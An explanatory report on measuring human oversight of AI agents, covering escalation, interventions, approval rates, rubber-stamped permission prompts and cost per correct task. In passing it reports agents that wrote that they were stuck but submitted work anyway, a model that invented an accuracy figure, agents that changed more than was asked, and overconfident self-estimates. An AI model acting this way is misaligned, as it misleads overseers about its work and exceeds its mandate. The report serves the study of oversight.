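*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. Half of its 300 tasks involved software engineering and half involved writing SQL database queries. Annotators hid or muddled three to five necessary facts in each task. One database task, for example, asked for the number of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The agent could ask questions of a simulated colleague, a language model that supplied a missing fact only if the agent asked specifically about it.

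Precision here is the share of questions that targeted a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps the agent asked about. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and task type | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
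| GPT-5.4, SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |

The low pass rates are partly due to how the tasks were chosen and scored. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent fails a task if it misses a single gap. If an agent has an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in about 14% of attempts. Many ordinary tasks have no missing information, so these pass rates are a poor guide to how often agents fail in live use. The recall figures are more informative. In software tasks, none of these early-2026 models asked about even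 half of what it needed to know.

Timing also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the description of an SQL task and could not inspect the database. Most gaps did not become visible until the work had begun, so an agent that assesses its confidence only at the start will miss them. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) proposes a method in which a smaller model keeps updating its estimated chance of success during the run and defers to a stronger model when that looks worthwhile. In simulations, the method's success depended on how well calibrated those estimates were.

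Agents sometimes notice a problem without asking about it. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Operators who can read the reasoning could add a rule that escalates such runs. Training may also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for questions that addressed a real gap and penalised irrelevant ones. Precision and recall rose on new tasks, and training on one of the two task types also helped with the other, though the test sets had only 30 tasks each.

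DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied the threshold at which models escalate. They gave eight models decisions that people had already made, such as whether to approve a loan, and had each model predict the outcome and then either act on its prediction or escalate. To separate caution from self-confidence, they also told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases. As that accuracy fell, GPT-5-nano began escalating half its cases at 91%, while GPT-5-mini did so only at about 53%. With the shop's threshold of 76%, GPT-5-mini would close far too many requests and GPT-5-nano would escalate too many.

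The models also misjudged their own accuracy and were overconfident in 201 of 304 comparisons. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but in individual conditions they ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A shop that checks calibration should therefore do so separately for each type of problem, such as damaged goods or missing parcels.

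DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told the models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. GPT-5-mini's share of correct decisions to act or escalate rose from 64.7% to 75.8%, and to 87.1% when it also had more room to reason. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, barely improved when given the costs alone, but rose from 62.0% to 78.8% when it had both the costs and more room to reason. After further training on worked examples, Qwen made almost no mistakes, even on a type of decision left out of the training. But the examples taught it to do arithmetic with an accuracy figure supplied by the researchers. Without that figure, it made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. A live refund agent has no such figure unless the shop estimates it from graded runs.

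Escalation can work much better when the reason for it is in the customer's own words. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that sorts fraud reports for the British bank NatWest. A separate model flags customers who want to end the chat or seem vulnerable, and in tests with trigger phrases its precision and recall both exceeded 90%. Recognising these customers is a different task from predicting the agent's own mistakes, and probably an easier one.

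### When the queue is too long

At ten minutes each, version A's 2,000 weekly escalations take about 333 hours, slightly more than eleven employees can cover at 30 hours a week each. If the shop has only 300 hours a week available, it can handle 1,800 requests a week, and the queue grows by 200 a week. After four weeks, 800 customers are waiting, and a new request at the back of the queue waits about three days.

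The employees could instead spend only seven minutes on each request, which would cut the load to 233 hours, but hurried employees make more mistakes. If 10% of their refunds were wrong, the errors would cost $5,000 a week. The same time pressure may explain the approvals without comments at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

A chat that is handed over late can also be harder to rescue. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 17-day experiment in August 2024 with 647 workers at Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that answered standard questions, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. With the agent, chats became shorter and repeat contacts changed little, but customers gave substantially lower ratings to the chats that the agent was eligible to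 handle.

The outcome depended on why the agent had escalated. Workers maintained service quality when they took over problems the agent could not solve, but they did less well when the customer was already frustrated. In those cases they also sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Alibaba randomised the workers but not the reasons for escalation, so some of the frustrated customers may have had harder problems from the start. Still, the pattern suggests that a shop should not wait until customers are angry to escalate, and a three-day queue will probably anger some who were calm when the agent handed them over.

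Running more agents can also overwhelm the people who answer them. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study Anthropic published in October 2026 about its own workforce. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half the work week. One engineer compared the work to babysitting a child who sounds equally alarmed about minor and serious problems.

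The shop can reduce this problem by sorting its queue by expected loss, which is the chance of an error times its cost. If employees have time for only 1,800 escalations, they should get the 1,800 with the highest expected loss, and the agent should close the rest or tell the customer the answer will take longer. Switching to version B would also shorten the queue and save $6,000 a week in handling, but its 800 additional wrong closures would cost $20,000.

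## Intervention: when people approve, correct or stop an agent

An intervention is when a person interrupts, corrects, overrides or takes over from an agent on their own initiative. Escalations differ because the agent starts them. Approvals and rejections fall in between, because the software asks for permission and a person answers. A count that combines all of these is hard to interpret, because they happen for different reasons and at different moments.

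| Action | Refund agent | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | An employee allows a refund that the agent proposed | A developer allows a command |
| Reject | An employee refuses the proposed refund | A developer turns down a plan |
| Interrupt | An employee stops the agent before it pays | A developer stops the agent in mid-turn |
| Correct | An employee tells the agent that only the toaster came back | A developer reports that the fix broke the login page |
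| Take over | An employee makes the refund by hand | A developer undoes the change and writes the code |

A reported "intervention rate" can differ tenfold depending on what it counts. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts, meaning that their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model labelled the messages, and the developers had all agreed to publish their logs, so these figures may not hold for other users.

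Takeovers are a poor guide to how serious a problem was. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, found that developers took over most often when the agent had done more than they asked, in 13.3% of those episodes. According to the paper, this is probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to reverse.

### What an intervention rate is made of

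People can correct an error only if they notice it, and they don't always act on what they notice. They also sometimes step in when nothing is wrong. The share of turns with an intervention is therefore:

intervention rate = chance of a problem × chance that someone notices it × chance that they act + needless interventions

Suppose 10% of an agent's turns go wrong, and people notice 80% of the problems, always act on the ones they notice, and never intervene needlessly. They then intervene in 8% of turns. If they start to watch less closely and notice only 40% of the problems, the intervention rate falls to 4%, although the agent is no better. The table compares this with other changes, again with invented numbers.

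| Situation | Problems | Noticed | Acted on | Needless | Intervention rate | Turns with an uncorrected problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 8% | 2% |
| People watch less closely | 10% | 40% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| People ignore half of what they notice | 10% | 80% | 50% | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| The agent improves | 5% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| People watch less closely and step in at random | 10% | 40% | 100% | 4% | 8% | 6% |

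Three of these situations have a rate of 4%, but only one is desirable. The escalation rate is ambiguous in the same way, because it depends on both how often the agent makes errors and how well it recognises them.

A trace records that someone intervened, but not what they missed. To estimate how much people miss, the team has to grade a random sample of turns, as it does for missed escalations. If graders check 200 turns, find problems in 20 and see that a person stepped in on 16 of those, people caught about 80% of the problems. With only 20 problems in the sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The team can also plant errors and count how many are caught, which takes less work when real errors are rare. Both methods count a problem as caught only if someone noticed it and acted. To separate the two, the team would have to ask people what they saw and chose to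 ignore.

### Anthropic's study of live use

The largest public data set on interventions comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of millions of interactions. Its findings about interventions come mostly from Claude Code, because the company can follow sessions there from start to finish.

When Anthropic collected the data, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch to full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose over a similar range of experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic's explanation is that new users checked each action before it happened and so rarely had a reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and stepped in when something went wrong.

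This fits the definitions above. When a new user refuses a command, the agent stops, but that counts as a rejection, not an interruption. Suppose that in 100 turns each, a new user refuses four commands and interrupts five times, while an experienced user refuses nothing and interrupts nine times. Both have stopped the agent nine times, but the interruption rate is 5% for the new user and 9% for the experienced one.

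There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic raises itself. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and they may also have learned to recognise trouble sooner. Part of the rise in auto-approval may reflect people changing a default setting they never liked. The curves cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start.

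The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasizes how low the interruption rate is rather than its rise, since even experienced users interrupt only 9% of turns. Without knowing how many turns contained an error, nobody can say whether that is too little supervision or too much.

Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The fall is encouraging because success would probably not have risen if staff had merely stopped paying attention. The comparison is imperfect, because the success rate covers only the hardest of four categories of task and the intervention figure is an average per session. The success rate also depends on Claude's judgment, since Claude sorted the sessions by difficulty and decided which ones succeeded.

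#### Why the agent stops and why people stop it

Anthropic also compared interruptions with the times Claude Code stopped to ask a question. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Interruptions rose with complexity too, but more slowly, and the agent asked more often than people interrupted. Claude then sorted 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by reason. The most common reasons were these:

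| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To add technical facts or correct the agent | 32% |
| To collect diagnostics or test output | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The request was unclear or left something out | 13% | They could carry on alone with the help so far | 7% |
| It needed a password or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step themselves | 7% |
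| It wanted permission before acting | 11% | Their requirements had changed | 5% |

At least 19% of the interruptions (the last three rows on the right) had little to do with an error by the agent. They belong in the last term of the formula, although the users would hardly call them needless. Even the 32% in the top row includes cases where the agent lacked a fact that only the user had. So an interruption rate of 9% doesn't mean that the agent went wrong in 9% of turns, even if users noticed every error.

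*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. The most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% selected a risky or destructive command. These are shares of developers who selected each reason, not shares of interruptions, so they cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's percentages. Both sources suggest that people mostly intervene to steer the work, and less often to prevent damage.

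The finding that the agent asks more often than people interrupt does not hold in Baumann and colleagues' data. Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Baumann and colleagues call the low share of questions surprising. Their open-source developers may give clearer instructions or work on simpler tasks, and the two studies may also have defined "clarification" differently. A pause to offer a choice between approaches, the largest category in Anthropic's table, could be counted as a question or as the end of a finished turn. Which rate is higher will remain uncertain until someone applies one definition to both data sets.

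In Anthropic's data on outside customers, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude estimated this from the text around each call. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude's "no person" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so the true shares are probably lower. However, customers may check the agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic cannot see.

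The study covers one provider's models between late 2025 and early 2026, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check Claude's labels. Claude Code's user base also doubled between January and mid-February 2026, so averages from December and February describe different groups of people. Nearly everyone in the Claude Code data writes software and can run the code to see whether it works. An employee watching a refund agent has no such test and may find it much harder to tell when to step in.

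#### Turn length and METR's time horizon

People can interrupt only while the agent is working, so longer turns give them more chances. The median turn in Claude Code stayed at about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users' habits and the product contributed to it.

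Anthropic compared these durations with an estimate from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for a task that an agent is predicted to complete half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 it was nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic took this as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, but noted that the two figures measure different things. An agent might do five hours of human work in 20 minutes, and METR's tests have no human interruptions or real consequences.

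The horizon has since grown considerably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put it at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, though the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still improving rapidly at skills used in AI research and were getting harder to measure. Turns have lengthened much less than the horizon. In Baumann and colleagues' sessions from 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code was 55 minutes. That could mean that people still hold agents back, or that newer models do more work per minute.

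### What an approval shows

Many systems require a person to approve risky actions, but a logged approval doesn't prove that the person checked the action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The company published these figures to support its decision to stop asking for permission by default, so it had a reason to make manual approval look weak.

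An approval rate of 97% can result from careful review or from no real review. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. A careful reviewer rejects all 100, plus 200 harmless ones because the plan has changed. A careless reviewer rejects 300 prompts at random, including three dangerous ones on average. Both approve 97% of prompts, but the careful reviewer lets through no dangerous commands and the careless one lets through about 97.

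Telling these cases apart requires knowing which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Given the sample size, the refusal rate for similar people is likely to be roughly 12% to 16%. The rate for ordinary users is less clear. The testers were probably less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. However, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and may have been more careful as a result. Even if ordinary users refused three times as often, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

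Willison (2026), a software developer outside Anthropic, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safer. However, Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider security claims.

Wu and colleagues' survey independently supports the point about approvals. In it, 64% of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the others, a difference small enough to be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). People who use agents heavily may both hear of more problems and see more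 prompts, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The answers are self-reported, and the sample came from social media, referrals and a paid panel.

The same survey may help explain why people look at plans more closely than at commands. Developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact lines that changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. A plan does too, because it describes the work in terms of what the user wanted. The 39% rejection rate may include many sound plans that users just didn't like, so it does not mean that 39% of plans were wrong.

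The refund shop can have the same problem. Suppose an employee has to approve every refund above $50. When the customer who bought a kettle and a toaster returns only the toaster, the prompt reads "Refund $75 on an order of $75?" The numbers match, so the employee approves it. If the prompt listed the returned items and their prices, the employee would see a $75 refund for a $30 toaster and would probably reject it. The rejection rate would rise because of the better prompt, even though the agent hadn't changed.

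The shop could also plant wrong refunds among the prompts, with payment disabled. If employees reject 20 out of 50, they catch about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. The shop should repeat the test when the number of prompts per employee changes, since people with more to approve have less time for each.

An approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. The 97% excludes users who have switched to full auto-approval and any actions that other users have told the software to stop asking about. As more experienced users adopt these settings, the figure increasingly describes newer users and the actions that still need permission.

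### Disengagement reports for driverless cars

California tried to measure interventions long before there were coding agents. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing driverless cars to report every "disengagement" annually. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the system detected a failure of the technology or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. Companies also had to report where each disengagement happened, what caused it, who initiated it, and how many miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

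Anyone could use the two published counts to rank the companies by miles per disengagement, but the ranking meant little because the figure also depended on where the cars drove and what the drivers were told. The same car meets fewer problems per mile on an empty suburban road than in a city centre, so the choice of roads changes the formula's chance of a problem. Instructions to drivers change the chance that a driver acts. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of doubt records more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and its tests may well be safer.

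In January 2020 Kyle Vogt, the founder of the driverless-car company Cruise, called California's disengagement reports "woefully inadequate" for most uses beyond the DMV's own, even though Cruise's miles per disengagement had just risen by 134% (Claims Journal, 2020). A DMV spokesman said that the reports were not meant for comparing companies, which tested in different ways, places and conditions. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which covers more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, repeats that warning. The reports also left out private roads, simulation, testing in other states and, most importantly, cars that companies ran under deployment permits. The figures therefore excluded the most mature services, much as an approval rate excludes auto-approved sessions.

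Even the definition was open to different readings. The regulation's text covers failures and cases where safety required the driver to take over. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the rules that replaced this regulation, the California DMV says that companies had to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". With the same cars and drivers, a company that followed the narrow reading would have looked better than one that followed the broad reading.

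California's DMV dropped disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules, announced on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require companies to report system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles travelled, with some provisions taking effect later. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. This excludes precautionary takeovers, but the company still has to decide what was a malfunction. A takeover may not count if the car worked as designed but made a poor decision.

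Hard braking can be measured without relying on what a driver noticed or how a company classified the event. Under the definition the DMV proposed in February, a braking event counted if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The car's instruments can record all of this. The refund shop can similarly count the refunds that exceed the price of the returned goods, whether or not an employee stepped in.

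### Presto's "non-intervention" rate

An intervention rate can also mislead if it counts only some of the people who intervene. Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In presentations to investors, the company reported that the system completed 95% or more of orders without intervention. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), this figure counted only interventions by restaurant staff.

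In the first version based on Presto's own technology, which restaurants began using in September 2022, software turned the customer's speech into text, and off-site workers, mainly in the Philippines and India, then entered every order by hand. In a more advanced version that Presto piloted from June 2023, these workers still entered about 70% of orders. If restaurant staff stepped in on five of every 100 orders and off-site workers entered all 100, the "non-intervention" rate would be 95% counting only restaurant staff, but 0% counting off-site workers as well.

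Some of Presto's managers saw the problem, and one warned in January 2023 that the company was advertising high accuracy while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Presto explained its use of off-site workers in filings from October to December 2023, after learning that the SEC was investigating. By then, it said its own technology had an average non-intervention rate of 85%, and only certain restaurants reached 95%.

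Presto also reported rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer without disclosing that another company's technology had achieved them. The SEC found that Presto had made materially misleading statements and ordered it to cease and desist from further violations. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The case concerned what Presto led investors to believe, and using people behind the scenes was not itself the offence.

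A team can make the same mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the refund shop hires an outside firm whose staff fix addresses and amounts before each payment goes out. If the shop counts only interventions by its own employees, the agent will appear to work alone far more often than it does. To avoid this, the shop has to record in the trace every human change to a run and the role of the person who made it.

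### Figures that belong beside the rate

Without a breakdown by task difficulty, an intervention rate can move in the wrong direction. Suppose people begin to trust an agent with harder work, and it improves at the same time:

| Turns | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 36 interventions in 900 turns (4%) | 18 in 600 (3%) |
| Hard | 20 in 100 (20%) | 60 in 400 (15%) |
| All | 56 in 1,000 (5.6%) | 78 in 1,000 (7.8%) |

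The overall intervention rate can rise even if people intervene less on both easy and hard turns, provided a larger share of turns are hard. Something similar may explain why Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more often.

The mix of users can matter more than the mix of tasks. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation, while differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. An influx of new users could therefore change an intervention rate substantially even if the agent stays the same. Following the same people over time avoids part of this problem, although they also gain experience.

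Severity should be measured separately, because a count of interventions goes up by one whether an employee rewords the agent's greeting or stops a $500 refund to the wrong customer. The shop could record how much each error would have cost if left uncorrected, or at least sort interventions into matters of taste, errors that are easy to reverse and errors that are not.

Timing also affects the cost of a correction. If an employee stops the $75 refund before the payment goes out, the correction is free. An hour later, the shop has to ask the customer to give back $45. Recording how many steps the agent took between the error and the intervention is useful, particularly as runs get longer than the ten steps or fewer typical of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey.

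What happened after an intervention shows whether it helped. Frequent corrections don't necessarily mean the work failed. In Baumann and colleagues' data, users pushed back or interrupted on half of all prompts, but a language model gave 87.5% of sessions a success score of at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback was probably ordinary steering.

The same data show how an intervention rate can miss a difference in quality. Users pushed back about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left almost all of it to the agent. But when Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code, they found that sessions left almost entirely to the agent introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 in shared work. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner reports some false alarms. Users also kept more of the agent's code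 when they left almost all the coding to it (65% against 56%), which could mean that the code suited them better or that they checked it less.

For the refund shop, the most informative follow-up is to compare the refund the agent proposed with the one the customer received. Suppose that in 100 interventions, employees corrected 70 wrong refunds, made 10 correct refunds wrong, and did not change whether the other 20 were correct. That is a net gain of 60 correct refunds, but the 10 new errors are a reason to review the employees' instructions as well as the agent's.

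## The cost of a correctly finished task

Version B of the refund agent costs $0.20 a run, half as much as version A, and it sends fewer requests to employees. But it makes more wrong refunds, which also cost the shop money. To compare the versions fairly, the shop has to divide everything it spends on a week's requests by the number it settles correctly. As before, all the shop's figures are invented.

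### What a run costs

| Cost | Example from the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Fresh input tokens | The customer's message, the instructions and each new tool result |
| Cached input tokens | Everything earlier in the run, which the model reads again at each step |
| Output tokens | The agent's reasoning, tool requests and replies |
| Tool fees | A paid check of the customer's address |
| Retries | The agent repeats a call after the warehouse system fails to respond |
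| Waiting | The cache expires while the customer looks for a receipt |
| Human review | An employee handles an escalation or audits a closed request |
| Repair | The shop recovers an overpayment or pays a missing refund |

The harness usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every step, so the total input grows much faster than the conversation does. Suppose each step adds 2,000 tokens. After 20 steps the conversation is 40,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 40,000 = 420,000 input tokens. After 40 steps it has processed 1.64 million, nearly four times as many.

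Caching makes this affordable because the provider stores text it has already processed and charges about a tenth of the normal input price to read it again. The 20-step run then has 40,000 fresh tokens and 380,000 cached ones, which together cost as much as 78,000 fresh tokens. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (2026) found that pricing all input at the full rate made one agent look eleven times as expensive as it was. A published cost per task is hard to interpret without knowing how the cached tokens were priced.

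Which type of token accounts for most of the cost depends on the provider's prices. In the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, cached input made up 59.5% of the cost and output only 11.2%. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of the Kimi K3 model on five coding tasks, in which output made up 51.1% of the cost but only 2.7% of the tokens. In Smékal's setting, shortening the instructions would save little, while reducing the number of steps would save a good deal.

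Waiting can cost money even though an idle agent uses no tokens, because providers delete cached text after a while. Zhu and colleagues found that most cache misses came after a person had paused to read, think or type. Extra model calls outside the main work are also easy to overlook. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) analysed a day of live traces from three agents and found that these calls and the text added by the harness were a major cost.

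### Why cheap tokens and cheap runs can mislead

A model with a low price per token may need more tokens per task. In *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026), GPT-5-nano had the lowest token price but made the most calls, 78 per task on average. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 56 and finished in about a third of the time. Failed runs also cost 1.27 times as much as successful ones, so a weaker model can lose its price advantage by failing more often.

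Falling token prices don't guarantee a smaller bill either. Rogelberg (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while use grew by 450%. Together, those changes would raise spending to 2.75 times its earlier level.

The cost per run covers all the tokens but doesn't reflect whether the run succeeded. An agent that gave up after one step would have a low cost per run. *Your AI models are healthy* (List, 2026) therefore recommends dividing all spending over a period, including on failed attempts, by the number of successful tasks.

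### Cost per attempt divided by success rate

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, gave this idea a simple formula:

cost of a correct result = cost per attempt / success rate

If each attempt has an independent 80% chance of success, the agent needs an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts to succeed. At $0.40 per attempt, a correct result costs $0.50 on average. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues therefore included a human expert as an alternative, so the cheapest option always has a finite price.

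Under this formula, a model with more expensive tokens can cost less per correct answer. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the expected cost of a correct answer was $2.03 when the options were OpenAI's o3-mini and a human expert, and $14.67 when they were GPT-4o mini and the expert. GPT-4o mini has cheaper tokens but solves fewer of these problems.

For the refund agent, the formula gives $0.40 / 0.74 = $0.54 for version A and $0.20 / 0.76 = $0.26 for version B, counting only correct closures as successes. These figures accurately record last week's spending on runs, but they don't predict the cost of getting a particular refund right by retrying, for several reasons.

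Repeated attempts are often not independent. If the order tool gives no price for the toaster, the agent will probably get that refund wrong every time. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the rest has a 50% success rate, but doubling the budget won't complete the other half.

Retrying until the agent succeeds also requires a way to tell whether it has succeeded. A mathematics benchmark has an answer key, and a programmer may have good tests, but the shop doesn't know which of its closed requests are wrong. Finally, the formula counts only the token cost of a failed attempt. When the refund agent fails, it may send $75 to a customer who was owed $30, and a second attempt could pay the customer again.

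### Adding people and errors

The shop can include these costs by using a broader formula:

cost per correctly settled task = (runs + human handling + wrong closures) / tasks settled correctly

Each term in the numerator is a cost in dollars. As in the discussion of escalation, an employee costs $6 per request and a wrong closure costs $25. The calculation assumes that employees always issue the right refund.

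| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 × $0.40 = $4,000 | 10,000 × $0.20 = $2,000 |
| Human handling | 2,000 × $6 = $12,000 | 1,000 × $6 = $6,000 |
| Wrong closures | 600 × $25 = $15,000 | 1,400 × $25 = $35,000 |
| Total | $31,000 | $43,000 |
| Settled correctly | 7,400 + 2,000 = 9,400 | 7,600 + 1,000 = 8,600 |
| Cost per correctly settled request | $3.30 | $5.00 |

Version B still has a higher containment rate and a lower cost per run than A, but its additional errors cost more than it saves on runs and employees. Tokens are 13% of A's total cost and 5% of B's, so even free tokens would not make B cheaper than A.

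The result depends heavily on the price of an error:

| Cost of a wrong closure | A, total | B, total | A, per correct request | B, per correct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16,000 | $8,000 | $1.70 | $0.93 |
| $5 | $19,000 | $15,000 | $2.02 | $1.74 |
| $10 | $22,000 | $22,000 | $2.34 | $2.56 |
| $25 | $31,000 | $43,000 | $3.30 | $5.00 |
| $100 | $76,000 | $148,000 | $8.09 | $17.21 |

The two totals are equal when an error costs $10, but the costs per correct request are equal when an error costs $7.80. These prices differ because a wrong closure adds to the total cost and also reduces the number of correct requests that the total is divided by. If the price of an error includes everything the shop loses, the total is the better guide for a fixed number of requests. The cost per correct request is more useful for comparing weeks with different numbers of requests.

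Having employees handle all 10,000 requests would cost $60,000. Version B costs more than that if an error costs more than about $37, and version A does if an error costs more than about $73. The shop may not know exactly what an error costs, but it can probably tell whether the cost is above or below these thresholds. It also has to estimate the number of errors. The audit of 400 closures described earlier put A's wrong closures at 600, give or take 200, so A's total could be anywhere from about $26,000 to $36,000. The audit would add about $2,400 at $6 per request.

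### Published scores and costs

Many evaluations leave out cost. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers and found that only 30% measured economic impact.

Cursor publishes a score and an average cost per task for CursorBench, its set of coding tasks taken from real sessions. The first two columns of figures below come from its November 2026 results. The third divides cost by score, using the score as an approximate success rate. The last adds an invented cost of $100 for a developer to deal with each failure.

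| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost / score | Cost per task with $100 per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, high | 63.7% | $6.54 | $10.27 | $42.84 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, high | 57.3% | $4.57 | $7.98 | $47.27 |
| Fable 5.2, high | 56.5% | $10.51 | $18.60 | $54.01 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 50.0% | $2.85 | $5.70 | $52.85 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 43.8% | $1.41 | $3.22 | $57.61 |
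| Haiku 5.5, high | 37.5% | $0.31 | $0.83 | $62.81 |

Haiku 5.5 is by far the cheapest if failures cost only their tokens, and the most expensive of these six if each failure costs $100. Among all ten models Cursor lists, Gemini 4 Neon becomes the cheapest once a failure costs more than about $31, which buys little developer time. Cursor warns that small differences in score may be noise, and the models ran at different effort settings.

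### A few very long runs

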